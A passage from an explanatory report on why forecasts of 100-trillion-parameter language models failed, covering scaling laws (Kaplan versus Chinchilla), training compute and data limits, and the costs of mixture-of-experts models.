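If GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, Omdia's figure of 5% growth a year is far too low for the frontier as a whole. Growth from the Switch Transformer to GPT-5.5 would be about 41% a year, or a doubling every two years. That is still almost ten times slower than the rate Huang gave in 2021.

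### Grading the forecasts

Whether a forecast came true depends on what counts as a model of the predicted size. The strictest definition includes only dense models that a developer has fully trained. A looser one also includes trained sparse models, counting all their parameters. The loosest also includes capacity tests and makers' claims about what their machines could train.

| Forecast | Deadline | Trained dense models only | Trained sparse models also count | Capacity tests and claims also count |
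|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang: "multi-trillion" (at least 2 trillion) | End of 2022 | Missed; PaLM was about 4 times too small | Borderline, at about 2 trillion | Met |
| Feldman: GPT-4 with about 100 trillion | GPT-4's release, March 2023 | Does not apply | Missed by a factor of 56 to 100 | Does not apply |
| Huang: 100 trillion | End of 2023 | Missed; PaLM was 185 times too small | Missed; GPT-4 was about 56 times too small | Met |
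| OpenAI: a "human brain-sized" model (100 trillion) | July 2024 | Missed; GPT-3 was 571 times too small | Missed; GPT-4 was about 56 times too small | No OpenAI test known |
| *Moore's Law, but on Spice*: 100 trillion if size quadruples yearly | End of 2024 | Missed; PaLM was 185 times too small | Missed; GPT-4 was about 56 times too small | Met |
| Metaculus: any deep learning model with 100 trillion | End of 2025 | Missed; PaLM was 185 times too small | Missed; Grok 3 was about 33 times too small | Met |

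The middle reading uses GPT-4's highest leaked size and Musk's figure for Grok 3. It leaves out Alibaba's M6-10T, a sparse 10-trillion-parameter model from 2021, because it was trained for only about ten days. If M6-10T were included, Huang's forecast for 2022 would be clearly correct, and the 100-trillion forecasts would be too high by a factor of ten, except for Feldman's and OpenAI's, which were about OpenAI's own models.

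Without M6-10T, Huang's forecast of "multi-trillion" models for 2022 was close, since the term normally means at least two trillion parameters. The largest of the notable systems that Villalobos and colleagues collected had about 2 trillion, and GPT-4, which OpenAI finished that summer, had at most 1.8 trillion according to the leaks.

On the loosest reading, his forecast for 2022 was correct but predicted nothing new, because Microsoft tested ZeRO-Infinity with 32 trillion parameters in the month of his speech. The 100-trillion forecast came true only if we accept the claims of Cerebras and the BaGuaLu team, neither of which published a measured speed at that size. The largest language model test with a published speed, ZeRO-Infinity's, had about a third as many parameters.

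Counting capacity tests in Huang's favor would be generous. In Rev's transcript, he says soon after the forecast that "Training models of this scale is incredible computer science", and he was selling machines for complete training runs. Judged by the models such runs produced, "100 trillion by 2023" was too high by a factor of at least ten, and more likely 50 or more.

The Metaculus forecasts should be judged differently, because the 2020 question asked about any deep learning model. When it resolved as "Yes", no trained language model was close to 100 trillion parameters. Only a capacity claim or a recommendation system could have justified that resolution. Recommendation systems have huge lookup tables, which make their parameter counts hard to compare with those of language models. Still, the forecasters were right about the question as written. They were also right to give low odds on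 Metaculus' later question about dense models, since PaLM was still the largest one described by the end of 2025.

One forecast from 2021 is not yet due. The slower path in *Moore's Law, but on Spice* starts with the Switch Transformer's parameter count, doubles it every year, and passes 100 trillion parameters in January 2027. That is about 36 times the size of Kimi K3 and about ten times Li's central estimate for GPT-5.5.

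## How much computing would a dense 100-trillion-parameter model have needed?

No developer has described a trained dense model with even 1 trillion parameters. The computing required is a large part of the reason. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, a dense 100-trillion-parameter model would have needed 6 × 10^26 FLOP for each trillion tokens of training text, about 30 times Epoch AI's estimate for all of GPT-4's training. The total depends on how much text the model needs. Researchers gave two very different answers, in 2020 and 2022, and the second implies nearly 3,000 times as much computing as the first.

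### The 2020 scaling law

Four months before GPT-3 appeared, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported how a language model's prediction error falls as the model gets more parameters, text or compute. The team, most of whom worked at OpenAI, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that doubling the parameters, with ample text, cut the error by about 5%.

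They then worked out how best to split a fixed compute budget between model size and training tokens. Larger models learned more from each token, so the best use of the budget was to train a very large model and stop long before it had learned all it could. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73, and the number of tokens as compute to the power 0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as many tokens.

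Developers seem to have followed the advice. Most of the largest dense models of 2020 and 2021 were trained on about 300 billion tokens of text, although they ranged from 175 billion to 530 billion parameters.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that their law must break down at or before around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, though their estimate of that point could be off by a factor of ten either way. The law let the amount of text grow so slowly that, by then, it predicted a lower error than their measurements suggested was possible with so little text. A 100-trillion-parameter model would have about 100 times as many parameters as a model at that point.

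### The Chinchilla experiment

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reported a different result from DeepMind. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways:

1. They trained models of each size on four different amounts of text, then found which run had the lowest error at each of 1,500 levels of compute.
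2. They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. The smallest models had too few parameters and the largest got too little text, so the error formed a valley, with the best size at the bottom.
3. They fitted one formula to all the results: error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the error that even a perfect model would make. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it gets more text.

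The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively. With ten times the compute, the best model would therefore have roughly three times as many parameters and be trained on roughly three times as many tokens. For the largest models of the time, the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter, but GPT-3 had used 1.7 and Megatron-Turing NLG 0.5.

DeepMind had already trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters. The three methods suggested that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have only 40 to 70 billion. The team trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the MMLU test of general knowledge, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did worse in only four of the 57 subjects. It also beat the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on three of four common-sense tests.

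This was a single comparison between two large models, and some of Chinchilla's lead may have come from a better training algorithm. But Gopher scored lower on nearly every test despite having four times as many parameters.

The third method was flawed. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of DeepMind's results from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, then fitted the formula again. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the other two methods. The original margin of error was also implausibly small, since it would have required about 600,000 training runs and DeepMind probably had fewer than 500. One of DeepMind's lead researchers confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected exponent is 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.02, and the best ratio is again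 about 20 tokens per parameter.

The corrected formula shows what Gopher lacked. The table leaves out E, which is the same for every model, and gives the rest of the error in nats per token, the usual unit:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Error from limited size | Error from limited text | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.182 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.157 |
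| Brain-scale, with GPT-3's text | 100 trillion | 300 billion | 0.007 | 0.132 | 0.139 |
| Hypothetical small model | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.072 | 0.066 | 0.138 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable error came from training on too little text, which more parameters could not fix. As the last two rows show, a 100-trillion-parameter model trained on GPT-3's text would predict no better than a 100-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, which needs 150 times less compute.

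Those two rows are extrapolations far beyond the data, and the formula probably overstates how well the brain-scale model would perform. DeepMind's results include five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, which did much worse than the formula predicts. Besiroglu and colleagues could not explain these runs and left them out of the fit. The brain-scale model would have 0.003 tokens per parameter.

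### Why did the two studies disagree?

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. The 2020 study had used one long schedule for every model, so shorter runs ended while the rate was still high, and their errors were larger than necessary.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation. They reproduced the 2020 result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then corrected one suspected flaw after another. On one of their two sets of text, the exponent for the best model size fell as follows:

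| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| 2020 method | 0.84 |
| Count the final layer's arithmetic | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Fit the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the training settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

(The 2020 study's own raw exponent was 0.88. It became 0.73 after an adjustment for batch size, the number of tokens a model processes between updates.)

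The 2020 study did not count the arithmetic in the final layer, which scores every possible next token. That arithmetic is roughly 10% of the computation in larger models but about 90% in the smallest. The study also used a warm-up, an opening period in which the learning rate rises from near zero, of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. That was as long as the best full training run for some of the small models. Those models needed extra text to get past the warm-up, so the need for text seemed to grow more slowly with compute than it really does.

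Fitting the learning-rate schedule to each run made little difference, and the last row matches DeepMind's exponent without lowering the learning rate during training. DeepMind evidently had the right scaling law, but its explanation of why the earlier law differed was mostly wrong.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, put more weight on how the 2020 study counted parameters. That study left out the table that converts tokens into numbers, which can hold half of a small model's parameters but almost none of a large model's. A count without the table therefore grows proportionally faster than the true total. When they applied this count to DeepMind's formula at the model sizes used in 2020, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted the table and 0.74 when they didn't.

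The two explanations overlap, and they differ mainly because Pearce and Song did not examine the warm-up. In both, the 2020 exponent results from distortions that are large in small models and fade in big ones. An exponent near 0.5 is therefore the better choice for extrapolating to 100 trillion parameters.

Later checks support this. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the model sizes in DeepMind's paper can be interpreted in three ways, which differ by up to 15%, but that the best ratio stays near 20 under all three. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reports an exponent of one half for both DeepMind's data and Farseer, a second collection of training runs.

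The exact formula is less settled. *Skaling* (2026) proposes one that fitted the Farseer runs better than DeepMind's type of formula and mostly made smaller errors outside the fitted range. Extending DeepMind's formula to 100 trillion parameters therefore gives an uncertain estimate of the computing needed, even if the exponent is right.

### Calculating the cost

Kaplan and colleagues give the best size as 1.3 billion parameters times C^0.73, where C is compute in petaFLOP-days (8.64 × 10^19 FLOP each). For 100 trillion parameters:

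- 100 trillion ÷ 1.3 billion ≈ 77,000
- 77,000^(1/0.73) ≈ 4.9 million petaFLOP-days
- 4.9 million × 8.64 × 10^19 ≈ 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP

The minimum of about 4.25 × 10^26 FLOP assumes very small batches, and therefore a very slow run. At the recommended batch size, the requirement doubles to 8.5 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to train the model on about 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla, a model 1,400 times smaller, was trained on the same amount of text.

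The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a much higher cost:

- 20 × 100 trillion = 2 quadrillion tokens
- 6 × 10^14 × (2 × 10^15) = 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP

For comparison, Epoch AI puts the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 72 days. The last column of this table scales up that run:

| Rule for the amount of text | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | H100s needed for 72 days |
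|---|---|---|---|
| Same as GPT-3 | 300 billion | 1.8 × 10^26 | 72,000 |
| 2020 law | 1.4 trillion | 4.3–8.5 × 10^26 | 170,000–340,000 |
| DeepMind's formula, corrected | 1.3 quadrillion | 7.7 × 10^29 | 310 million |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 2 quadrillion | 1.2 × 10^30 | 480 million |
| DeepMind's formula, as first published | 26 quadrillion | 1.6 × 10^31 | 6 billion |

Lex Fridman estimated in 2020 that the training run in the first row would cost $2.6 billion. At the same price per FLOP, training on 20 tokens per parameter would have cost about $17 trillion.

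The estimates in the lower rows are rough. DeepMind's projections stop at 10 trillion parameters, which it estimated would need 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP. Changing the corrected exponent by one standard error also changes the compute estimate for 100 trillion parameters by nearly a factor of two. Still, every estimate based on the 2022 work is at least 900 times the higher figure from the 2020 law.

Even the 2020 paper gives a reason to expect that more computing would be needed. It has a separate formula for how much text a model needs to avoid overfitting when trained almost to completion. For 100 trillion parameters, the formula gives about 115 trillion tokens, and a single pass through them would take 7 × 10^28 FLOP.

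A developer set on 100 trillion parameters could save compute by training the model on less text than is ideal for its size. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model 2.2 times the best size needs only 20% more compute to reach the same error, and the corrected DeepMind formula gives almost the same figure. A 100-trillion-parameter model could therefore match an ideal one of 45 trillion for about 3 × 10^29 FLOP, a quarter of the compute in the table. But the smaller model would predict equally well and take less compute to train and run, so the only reason to build the larger one would be the parameter count itself. Porian and colleagues note that by 2024 developers were increasingly training medium-sized models on more text than is ideal for their size.

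The choice of scaling law also changes when a brain-scale model would have made sense. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year. Starting from GPT-3 in 2020, compute growing at that rate would reach the 2020 law's figure between mid-2025 and early 2026. A forecaster who trusted that law could reasonably have expected a dense 100-trillion-parameter model by the middle of the decade. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, compute would not reach the required level until 2031.

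Epoch AI thinks a budget of 2 × 10^29 FLOP will probably be feasible by 2030. That budget would suit a dense model with about 41 trillion parameters, trained on about 820 trillion tokens.

### Is there enough text?

Two quadrillion tokens may be more text than developers can find. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later updated) estimates that the part of the web that search engines index held about 510 trillion tokens in 2024. The range is wide, from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, mainly because nobody outside Google knows how many pages its index contains.

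They expect developers to keep only 10% to 40% of this text after removing duplicates and low-quality pages. But developers can also train a model on the same text several times, which they think can be as useful as having up to five times as much text. The two adjustments nearly cancel out, leaving the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens. That is a fifth of what a brain-scale model would need, and enough for a dense model of 20 trillion parameters. If the trends of the time continued, developers would use it all by about 2028.

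The web as a whole, including social networks and private messages, may hold 3,100 trillion tokens, which would be enough. But competing companies control the social networks and private messages, much of the text is of low quality, and training on private messages would seriously violate people's privacy. Paying people to write more would hardly help. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. At that pace, producing 2 quadrillion tokens would take 23 years.

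Other kinds of data might fill the gap. Epoch AI estimated that between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens would be available by 2030 if images, video and repeated use of data were included. The two quadrillion needed is well within that range, though it is unclear whether so much video would improve a model's command of language. Developers could also train on text written by other models. Epoch AI roughly calculates that producing good enough text would take about as much compute as the training itself, which would double the total to 2.4 × 10^30 FLOP. Text is therefore a less definite limit than compute, and Epoch AI expects shortages of electricity and chips to slow developers down first.

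### How much does the Chinchilla result explain?

The law DeepMind published in March 2022 gave developers a good reason not to build a dense model with 100 trillion parameters. But it cannot explain the flat trend that Villalobos and colleagues found among the largest models, because that trend began earlier.

Megatron-Turing NLG, the largest dense model of 2021, followed the 2020 law fairly closely. Its 530 billion parameters and 270 billion tokens imply about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, only 2.7 times GPT-3's compute. For that much compute, at the recommended batch size, the 2020 law gives a best size of about 650 billion parameters. Microsoft and Nvidia therefore had reason to stay well below a trillion parameters even without DeepMind's result.

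Nvidia's forecast for 2023 would have failed even if the 2020 law had been correct. Under that law, doubling model size every two and a half months requires compute to grow nearly 100-fold a year, but it was growing about fourfold. The law's minimum compute for 100 trillion parameters, 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP, is about 20 times what GPT-4 used. Fourfold annual growth in compute allows model size to double about every eight months under the 2020 law and every twelve under the 2022 law. Most of the error in the 2023 date therefore came from ignoring how much compute training would require, and the Chinchilla result then delayed the goal by several more years.

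Competition may have contributed to the plateau. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that after GPT-3's tenfold jump, researchers mainly built large models to outperform it, which did not require another tenfold jump. Jurassic-1, a rival from 2021, had 178 billion parameters, 3 billion more than GPT-3.

OpenAI may also have changed course before DeepMind published. In September 2021, Altman reportedly said that GPT-4 would use far more compute without being much larger, which matches what DeepMind recommended six months later. But the notes of his remark are unreliable, and GPT-4 was probably sparse, so this is only weak evidence that OpenAI had reached the same conclusion independently.

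## Why did sparse models not reach 100 trillion parameters either?

A sparse model avoids most of the arithmetic that a dense 100-trillion-parameter model requires. Suppose a model held 100 trillion parameters but used only 100 billion of them on each token, about as many as Kimi K3 does. Training it on 20 tokens per active parameter would take 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a millionth of what the dense model needs and under a tenth of what GPT-4 took, so OpenAI clearly had enough compute to do it in 2022. But parameters that go unused on most tokens bring diminishing gains, and they still take up memory and add to the traffic between chips.

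### How a router chooses an expert

Google's Switch Transformer of January 2021 uses the simplest form of routing. Earlier researchers had assumed that a router must send each token to at least two experts so that it could learn by comparing them. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, found that one was enough. With four experts, A to D, a single token passes through the layer like this:

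1. The router multiplies the numbers that represent the token by its own weights, which gives each expert a score, say 2, 1, 0 and 0.
2. It turns the scores into shares that add up to one, by raising the constant e to each score and dividing by the total. The shares are about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08.
3. Expert A has the largest share, so it processes the token. The other three do nothing.
4. The layer multiplies A's output by 0.61 and passes the result on.

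The multiplication in the last step lets the router learn. It makes the output depend on the share, so the training program can calculate how a small change in the router's weights would change the error. A fifth expert would add only one more score to the arithmetic.

An expert can be sent more tokens than it can process, because the software has to fix each expert's capacity in advance. Fedus and colleagues set this capacity by dividing the number of tokens by the number of experts and adding a margin. With eight tokens, four experts and a margin of 50%, each expert has room for three. If five tokens are sent to one expert, two of them skip the layer. A wider margin would let the expert process them, but it would also leave more slots empty in other experts and waste computation.

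To spread tokens evenly across the experts, the training program adds a penalty to the error. For each expert, it multiplies the fraction of tokens the expert received by the average probability the router assigned to it. It then sums these products and multiplies the total by the number of experts. With four experts, the result is 1 for an even spread and 4 if the router sends every token to one expert with full confidence. This result is weighted by 0.01 so that it doesn't swamp the main goal of predicting text. In the experiments, typically fewer than 1% of tokens were not processed by an expert.

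### What the Switch Transformer gained

Fedus and colleagues compared two large sparse models with the dense T5-XXL:

| Model | Total parameters | Arithmetic per sequence of text | Prediction error after 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL (dense) | 11 billion | 6.3 trillion FLOP | 1.095 |
| Switch-XXL | 395 billion | 6.3 trillion FLOP | 1.008 |
| Switch-C | 1.57 trillion | 0.89 trillion FLOP | 1.043 |

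Switch-C, which had 1.6 trillion parameters, had a lower error than T5-XXL with a seventh of the arithmetic, so the extra parameters helped. But Switch-XXL had an even lower error with a quarter of Switch-C's parameters and seven times its arithmetic. After fine-tuning on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, Switch-XXL scored 89.6 and Switch-C 87.7. Fedus and colleagues found this gap surprising because the two models had such similar prediction errors, and wrote of a "poorly understood dependence" between fine-tuned quality, arithmetic per token and parameter count. A developer who added experts without adding arithmetic could therefore end up with a larger but worse model.

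### M6-10T: ten trillion parameters in ten days

Alibaba went six times further in October 2021. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *M6-10T*, describe a sparse model with 48 layers, each with 10,240 experts of about 20.4 million parameters:

48 × 10,240 × 20.4 million ≈ 10 trillion

They trained it on 512 Nvidia V100 chips in about ten days. The chips could not hold all the parameters, and moving some of them to and from the servers' ordinary memory, as ZeRO-Infinity does, lengthened each training step to about 180 seconds. To get around this, they used a two-stage method called "Pseudo-to-Real".

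In the first stage, all 48 layers share one set of parameters. A token still passes through 48 layers of calculation, but the machine stores only one layer's worth of parameters, about 210 billion. Everything fits on the chips, and a step takes 14 seconds. In the second stage, the software copies the shared set into every layer and trains the 48 copies separately. The switch itself does not change the model's outputs, and the layers begin to differ only with further training. Lin and colleagues propose testing the second stage at intervals, for about half an hour each time, and switching once the error falls faster there than in the first.

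If all ten days went into steps of those two lengths, about 11,000 of the run's 15,000 steps took place in the first stage, so the model had 10 trillion separate parameters for only about 4,000 steps. If each sample had 512 tokens, as in the team's smaller tests, the run covered only roughly 30 billion tokens, a tenth of the number used to train GPT-3.

Lin and colleagues measured how well the model predicted Alibaba's own training corpus. The model did much better than a copy trained for the same time without the first stage, although they stopped training that copy after three days. It also had a lower error than their earlier one-trillion-parameter model after the same number of samples.

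Lin and colleagues did not report how M6-10T, their 10-trillion-parameter model, performed on any task. They reported task results only for a 1.4-billion-parameter model, on which their two-stage method beat ordinary training in equal time. With longer training, that model was barely better than one a quarter of its size at predicting a set of Wikipedia articles, and it was worse at summarizing news. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that whether a larger model would do better on practical tasks was still an open question. M6-10T had at least been trained for days, which the BaGuaLu team did not show for its 174-trillion-parameter model six months later. But M6-10T gave other developers little reason to want a model of its size.

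### What do extra experts add?

The first broad study of the question was discouraging. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models at DeepMind, with up to 512 experts. They fitted a formula in which N is the number of parameters a token uses, E the number of experts (adjusted so that its effect levels off) and L the prediction error:

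log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d

More parameters and more experts both lower the error, but the c term makes each doubling of the experts help less as the rest of the model grows. When extrapolated, the formula implies a model size beyond which adding experts no longer helps.

That conclusion depended on Clark and colleagues training every model, whatever its size, on the same 130 billion tokens. Other researchers replied in 2024 that sparse models keep their advantage at any compute budget if developers train larger ones on more text and also adjust the size of the experts.

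The scaling laws of 2025 are mostly consistent with the reply. For *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) trained more than 280 models with up to 5 billion total parameters. For a fixed compute budget, more experts always lowered the predicted error, as long as the developer also cut the active parameters and used more text. At 10^22 FLOP, the predicted best dense model has 18.8 billion parameters and 89 billion training tokens, while the best model with 32 experts has 12.2 billion active parameters and 137 billion tokens.

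A limit on memory changes the result, because the best number of experts then falls as compute grows. For a model that has to fit on one 80-gigabyte chip, the best number is at least 32 at 10^21 FLOP, 16 at 10^22, eight at 10^23 and one, meaning a dense model, at 10^24.

In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues at Apple (2025) also found that sparser models with more total parameters had lower prediction errors for the same compute. But each level of sparsity had a best total size, beyond which the compute budget ran out before the model had seen enough text to use its capacity. Sparser models also did worse on reading comprehension than denser ones with the same prediction error, as Switch-C had. Abnar and colleagues suspected that the sparser models did too little calculation per token.

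Adding experts reduces error only modestly. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, a January 2026 paper, fits a formula to models under memory and serving limits. In the formula, error falls with total parameters to the power 0.052, with small penalties for sparsity and for the number of experts. By this formula, doubling the total parameters by doubling the number of experts would cut error by about 2%. The formula probably overstates the gain for very large models, because it lets error fall toward zero, and no model can predict text perfectly.

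### How sparse should a model be?

In *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), Zhao, Fu and colleagues at Tencent fitted a scaling law to 446 training runs to find the best share of active parameters. Ignoring compute, the best share for a given total size and amount of text was 43% for a model of 20 billion parameters and 20% for one of a trillion. Extending the trend to 100 trillion gives about 8%. When they stopped adding active parameters once the gain seemed too small to justify the extra compute, the best share fell to between 5% and 9%. They tested models of only up to 9 billion parameters, so the 100-trillion figure is a very long extrapolation.

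In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Amazon researchers Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) fitted a scaling law to about 150 training runs and combined it with measurements of how fast a cluster could train each design. When they counted only arithmetic, the sparsest design was always the best, up to the limit of their data at 98.5% of parameters inactive. With a fixed number of days on a real cluster, the best designs had between 91.5% and 96.3% of their parameters inactive.

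Recent open models are close to this range. Kimi K3 has 96.3% of its parameters inactive, Qwen3.8 has 96.0% and Mistral Large 4 has 95.1%. Their developers presumably faced similar trade-offs, though Sarkar and colleagues considered clusters of at most about a thousand chips.

These shares bring back much of the compute cost that sparsity seemed to remove:

| Active share of 100 trillion | Active parameters | Tokens, at 20 per active parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
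|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 3.7%, as in Kimi K3 | 3.7 trillion | 74 trillion | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 8.5%, the densest of the best cluster designs | 8.5 trillion | 170 trillion | 8.7 × 10^27 |
| 100% (dense) | 100 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 1.2 × 10^30 |

Training compute grows with the square of the number of active parameters, because a model with more active parameters also needs more text. At Kimi K3's active share, a 100-trillion-parameter model would need about 80 times GPT-4's training compute. That is probably too low, since Ludziejewski and colleagues found that sparse models need more tokens per active parameter than dense ones. The low-compute design in the first row is sparser than anything in Amazon's data, so there is no evidence that it would work well.

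### Memory and traffic between chips

An idle parameter still needs a place in memory, because the next token might need it. Sarkar and colleagues allow 179 gigabytes per chip for Nvidia's B200. At one byte per parameter, half the precision most developers train with, the weights alone would take:

- 100 trillion parameters × 1 byte = 100,000 gigabytes
- 100,000 ÷ 179 ≈ 559 chips, or 70 servers of eight chips each

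Kimi K3 at the same precision would fit on 16 chips, or two servers. Both figures leave out the working memory a model needs for each user's conversation. Just holding the 100-trillion-parameter model in memory for training, at 16 bytes per parameter, would take about 9,000 B200s.

At $3 per chip per hour, the rate Epoch AI assumed for the older H200, 559 chips cost about $1,700 an hour whether or not anyone uses them. The owner would have to sell 168 million tokens an hour at GPT-4o's price of $10 per million to cover that. A company with millions of users could sell that many if the chips were fast enough, and most experts would be in use because many users would be sending requests at once. A hospital or university that wanted its own copy would pay for chips that sat idle most of the time.

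Placing experts on different chips also creates traffic, because each token's numbers have to travel to the chosen expert and back at every sparse layer. Switch-C represents a token as 2,080 two-byte numbers, so sending it out and back across 15 layers moves about 125 kilobytes, or 125 gigabytes for a million tokens. The backward pass adds more. Splitting the same tokens among more experts also gives each expert fewer to process at a time, which uses the chips inefficiently. Sarkar and colleagues calculate that on 512 chips, the sparsest design they compared took 1.7 times as long as the densest to do the same amount of useful arithmetic.

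This slows training but does not make it impossible. In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) modelled a three-month run on H100-generation chips. They found that moving data would start to reduce efficiency seriously above about 10^28 FLOP and would make runs above about 10^31 FLOP infeasible. Both sparse designs in the table with trillions of active parameters are below the first threshold, though the larger one only just. However, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that routers spread tokens perfectly evenly, which real routers don't.

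### Why heavy use makes smaller models cheaper

A developer also pays each time someone uses the model. Ludziejewski and colleagues add the two costs together, where N is the number of active parameters:

total compute = 6 × N × training tokens + 2 × N × tokens processed in use

The factor for use is 2 because use involves only prediction. Suppose a model will process 20 trillion tokens in its lifetime, which 100 million people would reach in 200 days at 1,000 tokens a day each. According to the corrected DeepMind formula, the two dense models below have the same prediction error:

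| | 100 billion parameters | 50 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 2 trillion | 5.2 trillion |
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Compute for 20 trillion tokens of use | 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Total | 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP |

The larger model is cheaper to train because it has the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The smaller one costs 31% more to train but 31% less over its lifetime, and its total cost falls below the larger model's after about 3.7 trillion tokens of use.

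For a sparse model, this calculation limits only the active parameters, so a developer could in principle keep adding inactive ones. But if the best share of active parameters on a real cluster is a few percent, as Sarkar and colleagues found, a developer who halves the active count has reason to roughly halve the total too. The owner of a popular chatbot therefore has reason to stay far below 100 trillion total parameters, even with enough money to train a larger model.

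### Could the count still rise to 100 trillion?

None of these costs is fixed, and total parameter counts have been rising again in open-weight models. Outside estimates suggest they have also been rising in closed models, some of which may have about 10 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model of that size fits on 56 B200 GPUs.

Newer chips have made a 100-trillion-parameter model easier to store. At one byte per parameter, it would have needed 3,125 of the 32-gigabyte V100s that were common when Alibaba trained M6-10T, or 1,250 of the 80-gigabyte A100s that followed. It would need only 559 B200s, over 80% fewer than with V100s, and storing each parameter in half a byte would halve that number. More memory also makes sparsity more worthwhile. At 10^24 FLOP, Ludziejewski and colleagues recommend a dense model for a single 80-gigabyte chip but 16 experts for a server with eight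 of them.

Compute may no longer be the main obstacle either. If the largest training runs have kept growing fourfold a year since OpenAI finished GPT-4 in mid-2022, they passed 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP around the end of 2025. That is enough to train a 100-trillion-parameter model with the same share of active parameters as Kimi K3.

A developer with that budget could still choose a model a tenth of the size, with 370 billion active parameters, and train it for longer. But using the whole budget would take 740 trillion tokens, nearly twice what Villalobos and colleagues think the indexed web can supply even with repetition. Repeating text may also help less than they assume, since *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixtures of experts overfit more to repeated data than dense models do. If developers cannot find enough other data, they might eventually return to larger models.

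## Did forecasts based on training compute do better?

Model sizes levelled off after GPT-3, but developers kept increasing the compute they used for training. Forecasts that extrapolated compute were mostly more accurate than forecasts of parameter counts. But the best-known early compute forecast failed badly. If the compute trend OpenAI published in 2018 had continued until GPT-4's release, the largest training run would have used about 4,600 times as much compute as GPT-4 probably did. By comparison, Nvidia's parameter forecast for 2023 was too high by a factor of about 56.

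### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time

The analysis in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) runs from AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind described in October 2017. Where a paper gave enough detail, the analysts counted the operations directly. Otherwise they multiplied the chips' top speed by the length of the run and assumed that the chips had worked at about a third of full speed. For AlexNet the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaFLOP-days, which is close agreement. AlphaGo Zero used about 1,860 petaFLOP-days:

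- 1,860 ÷ 0.0058 ≈ 320,000, which is 18.3 doublings
- 61 months ÷ 18.3 ≈ 3.3 months per doubling

A line fitted to all the systems showed training compute doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than tenfold a year. OpenAI acknowledged that cost would eventually limit the trend. But it noted that the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware, and it thought growth could continue for several more years.

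Greg Brockman sounded more confident when he testified before two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives in June 2018. He wrote in *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, "We expect this trend to continue," and added that compute could increase substantially each year for at least five years. He also mentioned more than 45 start-ups that were designing AI chips.

A few weeks later, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how long anyone could afford this. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million. The compute used by the largest experiment was growing tenfold in just under a year, but the price of compute was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment would therefore rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years:

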